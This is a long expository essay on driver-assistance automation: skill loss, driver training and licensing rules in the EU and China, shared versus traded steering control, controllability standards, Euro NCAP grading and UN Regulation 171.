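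Aviation has decades of experience with autopilots, and the usual cautionary example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Inconsistent airspeed readings disrupted the autopilot, and the pilots made errors as they resumed control. The accident is weak evidence that their skills had faded, because the crew also faced conflicting instruments and surprise, either of which can cause errors even by a well-practised pilot.

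In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and others (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Casner and others suggested that pilots may keep these abilities better if they stay mentally involved while the automation flies.

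If driving is similar, people will still be able to steer after years of automation but will be worse at judging what to do. They might misjudge the speed of a car in the mirror, or fail to see that a lorry is about to pull out. This would make take-overs harder, since drivers already have more trouble understanding the scene than getting their hands back to the wheel. The loss would also depend on how people use automation. A Level 2 driver who watches the traffic keeps practising judgement but not steering, while someone who reads in a Level 3 car practises neither.

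The comparison between drivers and pilots has limits. Finding a position without a map takes a different kind of thinking from choosing a gap in traffic. Airline pilots also go through regular training and checks, while most drivers never take another test. Muslim and colleagues add that events develop faster on the road than in the air and that drivers are less qualified than pilots. For these reasons, drivers might lose more skill than pilots. But many drivers will stay in practice on the roads where their automation does not work.

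The few studies of deskilling in drivers rely mainly on what people say. *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports an online study in which initially acquiring driving skill had larger effects than losing it. People are poor judges of their own driving, and an online study does not measure how they drive. *What we can learn from pilots for handovers and (de)skilling* (Trösterer, Meschtscherjakov and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with three pilots about their use of autopilots. Interviews can suggest ways to maintain skills, but three are too few to show how common skill loss is.

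The experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues may offer the nearest thing to a measurement of skill loss. Distance driven per year helped to predict who avoided a crash, but years since the driving test did not, which would fit with recent practice mattering more than having learned long ago. Suppose a woman who drives 20,000 km a year hands 16,000 of them to automation. If the link with yearly distance were causal and applied only to driving by hand, her odds of avoiding a crash in that scenario would fall by about 18%, and a 56% chance would become 51%. This is a rough guide to scale at best, because people who drive a lot may differ in other ways, and all the participants drove regularly, so nobody had stopped practising.

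### Drivers who never build the skill

Drivers who start out with automation may never develop the manual skills that experienced drivers risk losing. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the people supervising automated plants still relied on skills they had built up as manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The same change may be starting in cars. Today's typical owner of a partially automated car drove manually for years before buying it, but a teenager who passes the test this year may have lane centring from the first day.

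Experienced drivers follow smoother paths and look around more efficiently than novices, and they learn this mostly by driving after they pass the test. Automation slows this learning. A novice who travels 10,000 km a year and lets the car drive 7,000 of them needs more than three years to get the manual practice she would otherwise get in one. If those 7,000 km are all on motorways, she may gain almost no experience of steering and braking at high speed, where she would have the least time to take over.

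Novices may also find it harder to supervise the car. An experienced driver can notice when the car brakes later than she would, but a beginner has no reliable braking habit to compare it with and may come to accept late braking as normal. Automation could also help beginners by preventing some of their crashes and leaving them more attention for watching other traffic. Researchers have yet to follow people who learned to drive with automation and compare them with people who learned without it.

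If the finding that initial learning outweighs later loss holds up, it suggests that someone with twenty years of manual driving can use automation heavily and keep most of what she knows. A beginner would not have that experience to draw on, and at a take-over request would be attempting an emergency manoeuvre at 120 km/h with less practice than any earlier generation of motorists had.

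## Training and testing drivers

Beginners could get some of the practice they lack before the car first asks them to take over, but few people arrange this. Most owners of partially automated cars get a manual and perhaps a brief explanation from the seller, and they learn the rest by driving. Tutorials, quizzes, simulators and coaching offer more, though some teach facts and others teach skills.

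### What each method can teach

| Method | Mainly builds | What the driver practises |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | Know-that | Nothing |
| In-car tutorial | Know-that, plus some know-how | Using the controls and recognising icons |
| Quiz | Know-that | Recalling facts without time pressure |
| Simulator or virtual reality | Know-how | Taking over, and noticing failures if the program includes them |
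| On-road coaching | Both | Supervising in real traffic, where failures are rare |

In a rough comparison across the Volvo test-track experiments, 31% of the drivers who had read a manual hit the obstacle, compared with 27% of those who had attended a class. That difference amounts to less than one driver in the smaller group. Both methods gave drivers facts but no practice in acting on them.

Drivers who misread a manual get no sign of their mistake, but a wrong answer on a quiz reveals it. However, quiz questions also prompt drivers to consider things they would have to think of themselves on the road, such as whether the cruise control has detected a stopped car.

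A simulator can show drivers failures they almost never meet on the road. If a car fails to react to a stopped vehicle once in 10,000 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year gets about one chance a year to learn from this, and the first may end in a crash. A simulator can stage ten such failures in an hour. But the driver then learns to expect failures more often than they happen on the road, and she may unlearn the lesson over thousands of miles without one.

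A coach in the passenger seat can ask the driver to predict what the car will do next, and point out when it brakes later than the coach would have. This trains prediction, which is where the Volvo drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road failed. However, a coach can't safely stage a silent failure at 75 mph in traffic, so coaching works best for a system's common limits.

### Experiments on take-over training

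Most controlled studies of training have looked at take-overs, which are easy to stage and time. In a simulator experiment by Payre, Cestac and Delhomme, 69 drivers had either simple or more elaborate practice with a fully automated car, and later had to take over in an emergency. Among drivers who had simple practice, those who trusted the automation more reacted more slowly, but the researchers found no such link among those who had elaborate practice.

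*A practitioner's View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) cites this result as evidence that suitable training can reduce the dangers of trusting automation too much. The evidence is indirect, and with about 35 people in each group, a correlation can appear in one and not the other by chance. The absence of a correlation also doesn't mean that the drivers with elaborate practice reacted faster.

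Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2019) tested whether training carries over to public roads. Sixteen people with no experience of automated driving learned about it from an on-board video, an augmented reality program or a virtual reality simulator. They then went out in a car that appeared to drive itself but was secretly controlled by a person. The results suggested that the virtual and augmented reality programs improved people's knowledge and helped them respond faster to take-over requests. But only five or six people used each method, so one unusually slow person could considerably change a group's average response time.

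Ebnali and others (2020) compared four groups in a driving simulator. One had no introduction to the automation, one watched a video, and two practised in virtual reality, one with simple controls and the other with more realistic ones. All three kinds of introduction helped at the first take-over, but only practice with the more realistic controls improved its quality. This fits Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how, since a video can explain when to take over, but steering around an obstacle takes practice with a wheel. After three take-overs, the other groups had caught up with the group that used the more realistic controls.

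Training therefore seems to replace the first few take-overs that drivers would otherwise learn from. This is useful if the first one is an emergency, but less useful for drivers whose cars make harmless take-over requests every day, because they will soon get the practice anyway.

Practice with one function may not help with another. Heikoop and colleagues describe a study by Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren in which drivers experienced with adaptive cruise control responded sooner when another car cut in. This advantage did not appear when the car was steering itself, with or without cruise control. The experienced drivers had learned on the road, so the study examined the effect of experience rather than of a training course.

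The largest gap in this research is how long drivers retain their training. These experiments tested people soon after they had learned, but a Level 3 owner might wait months for her first urgent request to take over. Some of the Volvo drivers crashed within two weeks of their class, and Beggiato and Krems's drivers lost track of limits they had only read about, though both results concern facts the drivers had learned. Practised movements may last longer, but testing this would require bringing drivers back after six months or a year.

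### What eleven driving examiners thought

On 11 September 2018, Heikoop and colleagues met eleven driving examiners from the CBR, the Dutch driving-test authority, for a two-hour discussion about meaningful human control (MHC). They had prepared questions such as "What transition of control would allow for MHC?", but the examiners needed little prompting.

The examiners agreed that manufacturers introduce assistance systems badly. Drivers often don't know how to use the systems in their cars, and nobody has taught them. One example was the parking sensor, whose first beep does not mean "brake now". The examiners worried that drivers who misunderstand such warnings will eventually ignore all of them. They didn't single anyone out for blame, because they thought nobody from developer to buyer was responsible for teaching drivers. They pointed out that examiners don't train novices either.

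They also agreed that unexpected behaviour by the automation is a serious safety problem. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control in slow motorway traffic may forget to switch it off before exiting. If the exit is clear, the car accelerates towards the set speed just as the driver needs to slow down for a bend. The system is working as designed, but the driver has lost track of which functions are active. Researchers call this a loss of mode awareness.

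The examiners objected most strongly to making drivers into monitors. They monitor learners for a living, and they said the work is very demanding and had required extensive training. They did not think it feasible to train everybody to do it, and they recommended dropping Levels 3 and 4.

That recommendation fits poorly with the SAE definitions. Heikoop and colleagues write that the driver's monitoring role grows at Levels 3 and 4, but the definitions require the driver to monitor at Level 2, not at those higher levels. The examiners' objection therefore applies most directly to Level 2 cars, which millions of people already drive.

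The examiners disagreed about training. Some thought that drivers could learn a highly automated car's behaviour only through repeated exposure, because its decisions come from a "black box" that no instructor can explain. Others wanted thorough classes before drivers ran into trouble, so that they could learn step by step to anticipate what the car would do. The two views can be combined, because a driver can learn from exposure without understanding the software, and an instructor can choose the exposure, starting with a clear motorway and moving on to roadworks and other cars cutting in.

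They also disagreed about how automation would affect existing skills. Dutch examiners assess whether a candidate can drive independently, carry out special manoeuvres and judge a situation. Some thought that a driver who lost the basic skill of driving independently would lose the other two too, while others expected the driver to still be able to carry out special manoeuvres.

The discussion provides useful testimony from people who watch new drivers every day, but no measurements. Heikoop and colleagues worked from minutes and the lead author's recollection, and they say the conclusions are theirs, not the examiners'. The eleven participants accepted an invitation to discuss this topic, so they may hold stronger views on it than their colleagues. The examiners' claim about monitoring deserves the most weight because it comes from their own work.

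### Whether training solves the right problem

Owners of cars already on the road need training in the limits of their current systems, whatever manufacturers build next. Heikoop and colleagues compare drivers with pilots, who train rigorously to work with automation in what is arguably a simpler environment. Drivers need no qualification in the automation they use, and when the examiners met, only a handful of private companies offered courses. Any system that still needs a driver will also have some limits, and drivers must know about them to allow for them.

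One objection to training drivers is that it makes them responsible for a problem in the system's design. If a system requires drivers to watch an uneventful road for an hour and then react within two seconds, a course can explain the task and let them try it, but it can't make their attention last. Manufacturers can then treat a crash as the driver's failure to follow the training, and have less reason to change the car.

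The examiners' own examples support the objection. A driver can learn in a minute what a parking sensor's beeps mean, but an engineer could make the first beep sound less urgent. An instructor can teach drivers to cancel cruise control before an exit, but a car with a map could automatically avoid accelerating on the slip road. Such design changes would help everyone who drives the car, including renters and borrowers, while lessons help only those who attend and remember them.

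A training course's effect depends heavily on how many drivers take it. In Mason and colleagues' survey, only 4% of drivers looked at the free information. If the same share took a voluntary course that halved a dangerous error among them, the error would become only 2% less common overall. A compulsory course that reached every driver and cut the error by a tenth would prevent five times as many errors.

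A compulsory course would still have to keep up with the technology. Heikoop and colleagues noted that Wikipedia listed 36 kinds of driver assistance system in December 2019, and suggested studying whether one course could feasibly cover them all. A general course could teach how sensors fail and how drivers can test their expectations of a new car, but not each car's particular limits, such as the Mach-E's 65 mph threshold, which may change with the next update.

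Researchers usually consider driver training alongside system design. An evidence review by NatCen, a British social research organisation, recommends clearer interfaces and feedback by sight, sound and touch, and also lists driver education as a possible remedy. Heikoop and colleagues cite a literature survey by Cabrall and others that found six approaches to the problem of supervision. Three change the task by avoiding supervision, reducing it or altering its form, and the other three train, support or inform the driver.

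The right approach depends on why drivers fail. Training suits mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge or practice, such as misreading a beep or braking too gently at a take-over. It is a poor remedy for lapses of attention, because the San Antonio driver and many like him already knew they should look at the road.

### The European theory test

*Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) updates the European Union's common rules on driving licences, and its preamble calls for theory tests to cover driver assistance and automated driving. Candidates will need general knowledge of the advantages, limits and risks of these systems. In particular, they must know where automated systems can operate, that these systems may issue take-over requests, and which duties the driver keeps while the systems are on.

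Point 2(k) of the directive's Annex II puts these subjects into the theory test. Point 7, which covers the practical test for cars, lists no exercise in supervising automation or answering a take-over request. A candidate could therefore explain a take-over request correctly and get a licence without ever having responded to one.

The directive sets minimum requirements, so European countries may test more than knowledge. The practical test still covers the manual skills that a driver needs after taking over. Supervision is harder to test, because an examiner cannot make a car's sensors fail on request in traffic. A fair test of it would probably need a simulator or a closed track at every test centre.

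The theory questions can correct the basic mistake about the driver's duties, which is to believe that a car that steers itself is driving itself. They are less suited to correcting false beliefs about a particular system's limits, because they have to apply to every make of car.

The questions will also reach the driving population slowly. Member states have about three years from the directive's adoption to write it into national law, and roughly another year before they must apply it. Even then, the questions are for new applicants, and nearly all of the more than 250 million drivers under the European licensing system, according to the directive's preamble, have already passed their theory test. If people hold a licence for fifty years on average, about 2% of drivers are new each year, so only about one driver in five would have answered the questions ten years after they start.

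### China's training requirement

China has tied driver training to the car instead of the driving licence, through its mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026. The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. Li (2026), in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have had a Level 2 system.

*组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (2026), a People's Daily article republished by the Taiyuan news site 太原新闻网, summarises what the final standard requires of users. Before using the system, they must read its instructions and complete training. While using it, they must hold the wheel, keep their eyes on the areas relevant to driving and respond promptly to alerts. They must also periodically reconfirm that they have read and understood the instructions.

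The article does not explain how a car will check that someone has completed the training, and it mentions no lockout. An earlier draft from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, 工业和信息化部's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), describes both in detail. The ministry revised that draft at least once before publishing the standard in July 2026. Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026) reports a second week-long consultation in April. The draft's figures may therefore differ from the rules for cars sold from January.

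Under the draft, the car had to check after every start whether the driver had completed the training, and the system would not switch on until this check was done. The car could recognise the driver biometrically, for example by face, or ask for an account name and password. *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* (Ge, 2025) lists this check among the draft's departures from the United Nations regulation on similar systems, which the draft otherwise mostly followed. The final standard also goes further than the UN rules on informing users and monitoring drivers, according to *组合驾驶辅助系统安全强制国标发布* (经济参考报 [Economic Information Daily], 2026).

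The draft separately required the driver to confirm, at least every 30 days, that she had read and understood the instructions. She could do this only while the car was stationary, and it took two distinct actions, such as a long press or a double tap, so that she could not do it by accident.

These checks would extend the training to drivers whom sellers miss, such as a second owner or a husband who borrows his wife's car. The password option is weaker than face recognition because a family can share one account. Under the draft, manufacturers were to warn owners to log out before handing over the car. Neither method shows whether the driver still remembers the training. The monthly confirmation is an even weaker test of knowledge, because a driver can double-tap the screen without reading it.

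The draft's lockout rules dealt with behaviour. For the most capable type of system, which can follow a navigation route, the alerts had to come no later than these times:

| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is seen to be watching the road | 5 s |
| Stronger alert | 10 s later | 3 s later |
| Warning to take control at once | Not required | 5 s later |
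| Car starts bringing itself to a stop | 10 s later | 10 s later |

A driver who never looked back at the road would thus have up to 23 seconds, or about 770 metres at 120 km/h, before the car began to stop itself. The system then had to stay off for at least 30 minutes. It also had to stay off that long after ignored eye alerts had twice led to a warning to take control immediately, or after three stronger alerts within any 30 minutes. Simpler systems that could not stop the car had to lock the driver out after ten seconds of continuous strong warnings.

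Losing the system for half an hour gives the driver immediate feedback, which a manual never does. But the draft rules counted only the later warning stages. Mueller and colleagues saw new Tesla users wait for the first message and then silence it, a habit that would have carried no penalty under the draft. An eye alert could also end once the driver had looked back at the road for 0.2 seconds, the same interval that the NTSB criticised in BlueCruise. A driver could look away for seven seconds, glance up, and look away again without adding to the count.

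Two other details would have weakened the penalty. The draft tied the lockout to the current ignition cycle, so a driver could apparently clear it by switching the car off and on. The car also had to prompt the driver to read the instructions after a lockout. That would help someone who had misunderstood their duties, but a driver looking at his phone probably knew them already.

The draft also set different pre-sale checks for the two requirements. To check the lockout, a tester would repeatedly let go of the wheel or close their eyes on a track, then try to switch the system on again. To check the training, inspectors would rely mainly on the manufacturer's documents. The difference is understandable, because a tester can see within an hour whether a lockout works, while the effect of training shows only in how thousands of owners drive. Regulators could measure that effect by comparing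 alert rates before and after the training became compulsory.

### Testing drivers more than once

A licence test shows what someone could do on one day, often decades before they first use automation. Calvert and colleagues compare refresher courses to software updates, which implies that drivers should return to training as their cars change. The European directive already requires drivers to prove their physical and mental fitness periodically, but nobody checks whether they can still brake hard or explain what their car does.

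Repeating the practical test for everyone would be expensive. If the EU gave each of its 250 million drivers a half-hour test every five years, examiners would have to conduct 50 million tests a year, which would take 25 million hours. If each examiner spent 1,500 hours a year on tests, the EU would need nearly 17,000 examiners, who would first have to learn how to assess drivers' supervision of automated systems.

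A narrower scheme could test only people who use Level 2 or Level 3 systems, or require a short session when someone changes to a car with a different system. With simulators, either could include a take-over and a silent failure. The cheapest version is a check in the car itself, such as three questions on the screen after an update that changes a limit. This would test the driver's know-that when it goes out of date, but not whether the driver can act on it.

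Any test that could take away a driver's right to use a system has to predict how that person will drive. The memory and coordination tests used by Schnebelen and colleagues were not accurate enough for that. A simulated take-over might do better because it is closer to the real task. But drivers who know they are being tested will watch the road, so the test will reveal little about how they supervise the car in everyday driving.

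## Designing automation that drivers can understand and correct

Where training falls short, manufacturers can change the car. They can adjust some features, such as the timing of an alert, to the individual driver, while other design choices suit everybody. A car should have only a few modes, which drivers can easily tell apart. It should also show drivers its limits, let them correct it without effort, and not give them tasks that people do badly.

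If cruise control and lane centring switch on and off separately, the car can be in four modes, and every further independent function doubles that number. The simulated car that Monsaingeon and colleagues used had only three, because its lane centring could not run alone. When the road markings wore away, the lane centring stopped, the cruise control carried on, and the lane centring later came back on by itself. After the last of three weekly sessions, participants rated how far they agreed that the cruise control stops when the markings disappear. On a scale where 10 was fully correct, the two groups averaged 5.3 and 6.0, barely above the neutral score of 5. A designer could avoid this confusion by making both functions stop together, but then the car would also stop braking automatically just as the driver had to start steering.

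Hidden functions and limits surprise professionals too. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) gives the example of the two Boeing Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The causes included faulty sensors feeding a new automatic control system that the pilots did not know the aircraft had. In the Mach-E, an icon that lit up above 65 mph could alert every driver to the limit that the manual left out, including drivers who never open a manual.

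Automation is easy to correct when a driver who sees trouble can steer or brake at once, without looking for a button, and the system stays on. In the IIHS survey of owners, people whose systems stayed on while they steered were less inclined to sit back with their hands off the wheel in an unnerving situation.

The last principle is the hardest to follow because Level 2 systems require drivers to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Designers who cannot remove this task can still leave some of the steering to the driver, so that noticing a failure does not depend on vigilance alone.

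### A display that warns of limits

In the experiment by Monsaingeon and colleagues, one group of drivers had an ordinary display that showed which functions were on. The other group's instrument cluster also showed a cloud that was yellow when the system was approaching a limit and large and red when it was about to reach one. A message gave the reason and the remedy, such as "Sharp bend, reduce speed to 85 km/h". When the steering assistance dropped out, these drivers heard descending notes and felt three jerks in the wheel.

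| Situation | Did the warnings improve knowledge of the limit? | Did they improve driving after the dropout? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bends | Yes | No |
| Traffic jams | Yes | No |
| Fog | No | Yes |
| Worn-away road markings | No | No |

The warnings never improved both drivers' knowledge of the system's limits and their steering in the same situation. For bends, drivers with warnings scored 6.2 out of 10 on whether the system had a limit, compared with 4.3 for drivers without them. In fog, drivers with warnings strayed about 0.30 metres from the middle of the lane after the system dropped out, and those without strayed 0.43 metres.

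Monsaingeon and colleagues explain this with Rasmussen's distinction between signs and symbols. The written message was a symbol that drivers had to read and think about. It stayed up for about 20 seconds before a bend but only 3 seconds before fog, so drivers learned from it in bends. The coloured cloud was a sign that they could see out of the corner of an eye and act on. In fog, drivers shown the cloud steered better than the other group, although they looked at the cluster no more. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and it does not account for the worn markings, where the warning was just as short and neither knowledge nor driving improved. Drivers also received the cloud, the notes and the jerks together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

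Where the markings had worn away, practice helped drivers more than the display did. Both groups strayed an average of 1.42 metres in the first session and 1.07 metres in the last.

Trust rose more among drivers who had the display of the system's limits, although it improved their driving in only one of four situations. Such a display could make supervision worse if drivers feel better informed and relax. It would be safer to show a simple sign that calls for one action and explain the reasons before the trip, when the driver has time to read.

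### When driver and car steer differently

A driver can also feel through the steering wheel what the car is about to do. Suppose a car has just overtaken a van on a two-lane road, and its system starts to steer back to the right without detecting a motorcycle there. The driver wants to stay left. The car's path then depends on how the system combines her steering with its own.

In haptic shared control, the driver and the system steer at the same time, and each senses the other's force. Suppose the system turns the wheel right, towards a motorcycle, with a torque of 1 newton metre, which feels like a half-kilogram weight at the rim of an ordinary wheel. The driver feels the pull as it begins. If she pushes left with 1 newton metre, the two torques cancel out, and if she pushes with 1.5, the remaining 0.5 turns the wheel left (leaving aside the forces from the tyres). But the system keeps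 pulling right as long as its planned path leads that way, so she has to keep pushing. If she lets go too soon, the wheel turns back towards the motorcycle.

In traded control, the driver and the system take turns steering. The system ignores a very light touch, but once the driver's torque passes a threshold, the system's torque falls to zero. She no longer has to push against the system, but with its resistance suddenly gone, a hard push can carry the car further left than she meant, towards oncoming traffic. When her torque has stayed below the threshold for a moment, the system gradually takes over again. But a driver who holds the wheel still on a straight road applies almost no torque, so the system can resume steering while she believes she is in control, and it may still not have detected the motorcycle.

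Traded control makes it clearer who is steering, as long as the driver notices each handover. Shared control has no handovers to notice and keeps the driver's hands on the wheel, but she may have to overpower the system when it steers wrongly.

### A motorcycle the system ignored

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of control in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four drivers wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel with force feedback. They had no pedals, and the car kept itself at 50 km/h. Each drive covered 1.4 km of rural road, where they overtook nine slower vehicles and met five oncoming ones.

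Each person drove once by hand and eight times with automation, four times in each mode, in random order. The traded-control threshold was 0.2 newton metres, about the force of a small apple resting on the rim, and the system began to return once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. On every automated drive, the system followed a path into one of the motorcycles without warning, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

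Under shared control, drivers reacted to the failure sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations. Their peak force on the wheel was lower (by 0.57 standard deviations), their minimum time to collision with the motorcycle was longer (0.35), and they intervened more often (1.37). The two modes did not clearly differ in how much the driver and the system pushed against each other, how smoothly the car moved, or how far it strayed from the system's path.

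The first and last of those differences partly depend on how George and colleagues defined the measures. They timed the reaction from the start of the system's faulty manoeuvre until the driver began to push against the system under shared control, or until authority passed to the driver under traded control. They also counted interventions differently in the two modes. Time to collision does not have this problem and is more relevant to safety, but it is statistically the weakest of the four results. With eight comparisons, there is roughly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong even if the modes are equally good. Shared control looks promising in this experiment, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

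### Feeling in control and being in control

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements on a scale from 1 to 10. Five of the statements were based on four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and others had proposed to help designers apply tracking and tracing.

| Property of a system under meaningful human control | What drivers rated |
|---|---|
| Its makers have defined the conditions, moral as well as technical, in which it may operate, and something keeps it within them | Nothing, because both modes had the same conditions |
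| People and automation have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation | "The car understood my intentions", "I understood its behaviour", "we worked towards the same goal" (paraphrased) |
| People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome | Having sufficient control |
| Every action of the automation leads back to at least one person who is aware of being responsible | Feeling responsible |

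The other two statements were about safety and trust. George and colleagues predicted fifteen links between these ratings and what drivers did at the wheel, but the data supported only one. The more drivers and the system pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. This result remains statistically significant after correcting for fifteen tests.

The car followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, and nothing the driver did could change its plan. Drivers still took it as a sign of understanding when the car resisted less. A manufacturer could therefore tune the steering to make drivers feel understood without improving what the theory calls tracking, which is how well the car responds to what they want.

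In another result that contradicted the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to feel *more* in control. George and colleagues considered that people who felt in control had become complacent, but this fits badly with the comparison between modes, because drivers under shared control reacted faster and also appeared to feel more in control. They also suggest that drivers who react late have to make a larger correction, which feels more like being in control. The link between slow reactions and feeling in control is fairly weak and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If it is real, a company that tuned its steering until customers reported feeling fully in control might pick the version in which they react latest. Questionnaires can show whether drivers like a design, but companies also need to measure what drivers do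 when it fails.

The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36, and many had little experience of automated cars. The controllers were deliberately simple. The shared version did not adapt its path to the driver, and the traded version gave no warning when control passed. Every drive included a failure, and the experimenters had told participants to expect errors, so the experiment tested how well drivers correct a fault they are looking out for, and it cannot show which mode keeps people alert through a hundred hours without a fault.

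### Whether ordinary drivers can cope

Controllability is engineers' term for the chance that the people involved can avoid harm when something goes wrong. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, divides it into classes. Engineers combine the class with how severe the injuries could be and how often the situation arises to determine how rigorously they have to develop and test the system. The last column below is a calculation and not part of the standard.

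| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can avoid harm | Size of a faultless trial that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone | |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | 299 |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | 29 |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | |

If a share *p* of all drivers can cope, the chance that *n* drivers picked at random all cope is *p* to the power *n*. If 90% can cope, the chance that 29 drivers all cope is just under 5%. So if 29 out of 29 succeed in a test, the true share is probably at least 90%. If 20 out of 20 succeed, the result supports a share of only about 86%. To show that a fault is "simply controllable", a manufacturer would need to test 299 people with no failures, so engineers have to rely heavily on analysis and judgement for that class.

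Participants in such a trial should be ordinary drivers with no special training, because a test engineer knows what a failing system feels like. Participants should not know when or whether the system will fail. Each person can be surprised only once, which makes trials expensive.

The Volvo test-track experiments come close to this design. In the two experiments where the car did not brake for the obstacle, 55 of 76 drivers (72%) avoided it, which would put the situation in class C3. These drivers had also received more instruction than most buyers do. However, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and the Volvo was working as intended, as was the Mach-E when its cruise control did not respond to the Honda. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by the limits of a system that has not malfunctioned.

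Controllability is also a legal requirement in countries that apply *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), UNECE's rules for approving Level 2 systems. The system's actions must remain controllable for the driver, even when the system fails or reaches a limit, and the manufacturer has to allow for the driver's reaction time. The manufacturer can do this by limiting the steering force, adjusting the car's position within its lane or monitoring the driver. The controllability clause doesn't specify what share of drivers must be able to keep control, so the approval authority has to judge the manufacturer's case.

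The regulation's numerical limits alone leave a driver little time to correct a fault. For cars, the regulation generally caps sideways acceleration in lane keeping at 3 m/s² and the rate at which that acceleration builds up at 5 m/s³. If a faulty system steered out of the lane as sharply as those caps allow, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with 0.85 metres on either side, would cross the line after about one second. A driver might correct the steering in that time with her hands on the wheel, but probably not with her hands in her lap.

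### Grading assistance against engagement

Euro NCAP, the organisation behind Europe's five-star car safety ratings, grades assisted driving separately, so buyers can compare cars on it. Its *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives up to 100 points each for vehicle assistance, driver engagement and safety backup. Vehicle assistance means how well the car controls its speed and steering, and safety backup covers blocked sensors, unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance. The grade depends on the safety backup score plus the *lower* of the other two scores. A car that helps the driver a lot but does little to keep her involved therefore gets no credit for the extra help.

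For example, an imaginary car scores 88 for vehicle assistance and 80 for safety backup. Its engagement score breaks down as follows.

| Driver engagement | Points | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer information | 13 of 25 | Full marks for honest advertising and a clear handbook, but none of the 10 for the name, which contains "Pilot"; the quick guide cannot play on the car's screen |
| System status | 22.5 of 25 | Clear display, but no sound or vibration when assistance drops |
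| Driver monitoring | 6 of 25 | Responds to long looks away, but not to repeated short ones or phone use; senses hands only by turning force |
| Driving collaboration | 23 of 25 | Co-operates with the driver's steering, but makes the wheel 50% heavier |
| Total | 64.5 of 100 | |

The car's total is the lower of 88 and 64.5, plus 80, which gives 144.5 out of 200. The thresholds are 100 for "Entry", 120 for "Moderate", 140 for "Good" and 160 for "Very Good", so the car is rated Good. If its assistance score of 88 had counted in full, the total would have been 168 and the rating Very Good. Improving the assistance further would not raise the total. Using "Assist" instead of "Pilot" in the name would add 10 points, and full marks for responding to the driver's repeated short looks away would add 6 more, bringing the total to 160.5, enough for Very Good.

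This puts the matching principle into a formula, since more assistance improves the rating only if the design also does more for the driver's part. The weights are debatable, because a good system name earns more points than the best possible response to repeated short glances, the kind of distraction that preceded the San Antonio crash. Points are also added together within driver engagement, so the imaginary car is rated Good with only 6 of the 25 monitoring points. Euro NCAP partly makes up for this by giving no driver monitoring points in the main star rating to a car that scores less than half marks for either monitoring or collaboration.

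The collaboration test measures how easily a driver can make a small steering correction without losing lane centring. At 72 km/h, the tester steers around an imaginary pothole and compares the torque needed with lane centring on and off. The car gets full marks for torque if steering with lane centring on takes no more than 2.5 newton metres, or no more than a third more torque than with it off. The car earns another 20 points if lane centring keeps assisting throughout the swerve. Lane centring may pause if the driver moves partly into the next lane and comes back, but it must resume by itself.

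Euro NCAP also rewards a display that shows whether the system has detected a vehicle ahead. A driver approaching a stopped car could notice that the symbol is missing and realize that the system has not detected the car. But she would have to look down when she most needs to watch the road, and people are slower to notice a missing symbol than a new one. The protocol checks that such features exist and work, but it involves only laboratory staff and sometimes a steering robot. Because no untrained drivers take part, a high grade does not prove that ordinary owners understand the car.

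### What UN Regulation 171 requires

A car can be sold in Europe without a Euro NCAP grade, but its Level 2 system may need approval under UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024. Under the regulation, the system is off, active or in stand-by, and stand-by is either ready or unavailable. The system must be off at the start of each trip, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. When the driver switches it off, no other function that continuously steers or controls speed may take over automatically. If the car also has a system that drives without supervision, the two must have clearly different status displays, because the driver has to watch the road when using the Level 2 system.

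The system must inform the driver of its status, any manoeuvre under way, any action she has to take, and any failure. It must also tell her when it has reached a limit, and give her "appropriate lead time" when it detects one coming, though the text does not specify how long that is. These warnings are possible only for limits that the system can detect. If it cannot detect one, the manufacturer has to document this and convince the authority that the system is still safe. No dashboard design can warn the driver of such a limit at the right moment, so the system may fail without her knowing.

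The driver must be able to override the system with the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. If she brakes harder than the system, it must not control the speed again until she reactivates it, but after she accelerates, it resumes by itself. The braking rule prevents the car from unexpectedly speeding up again. Its disadvantage is that a driver who has to press a button each time she brakes may wait a little longer before braking again.

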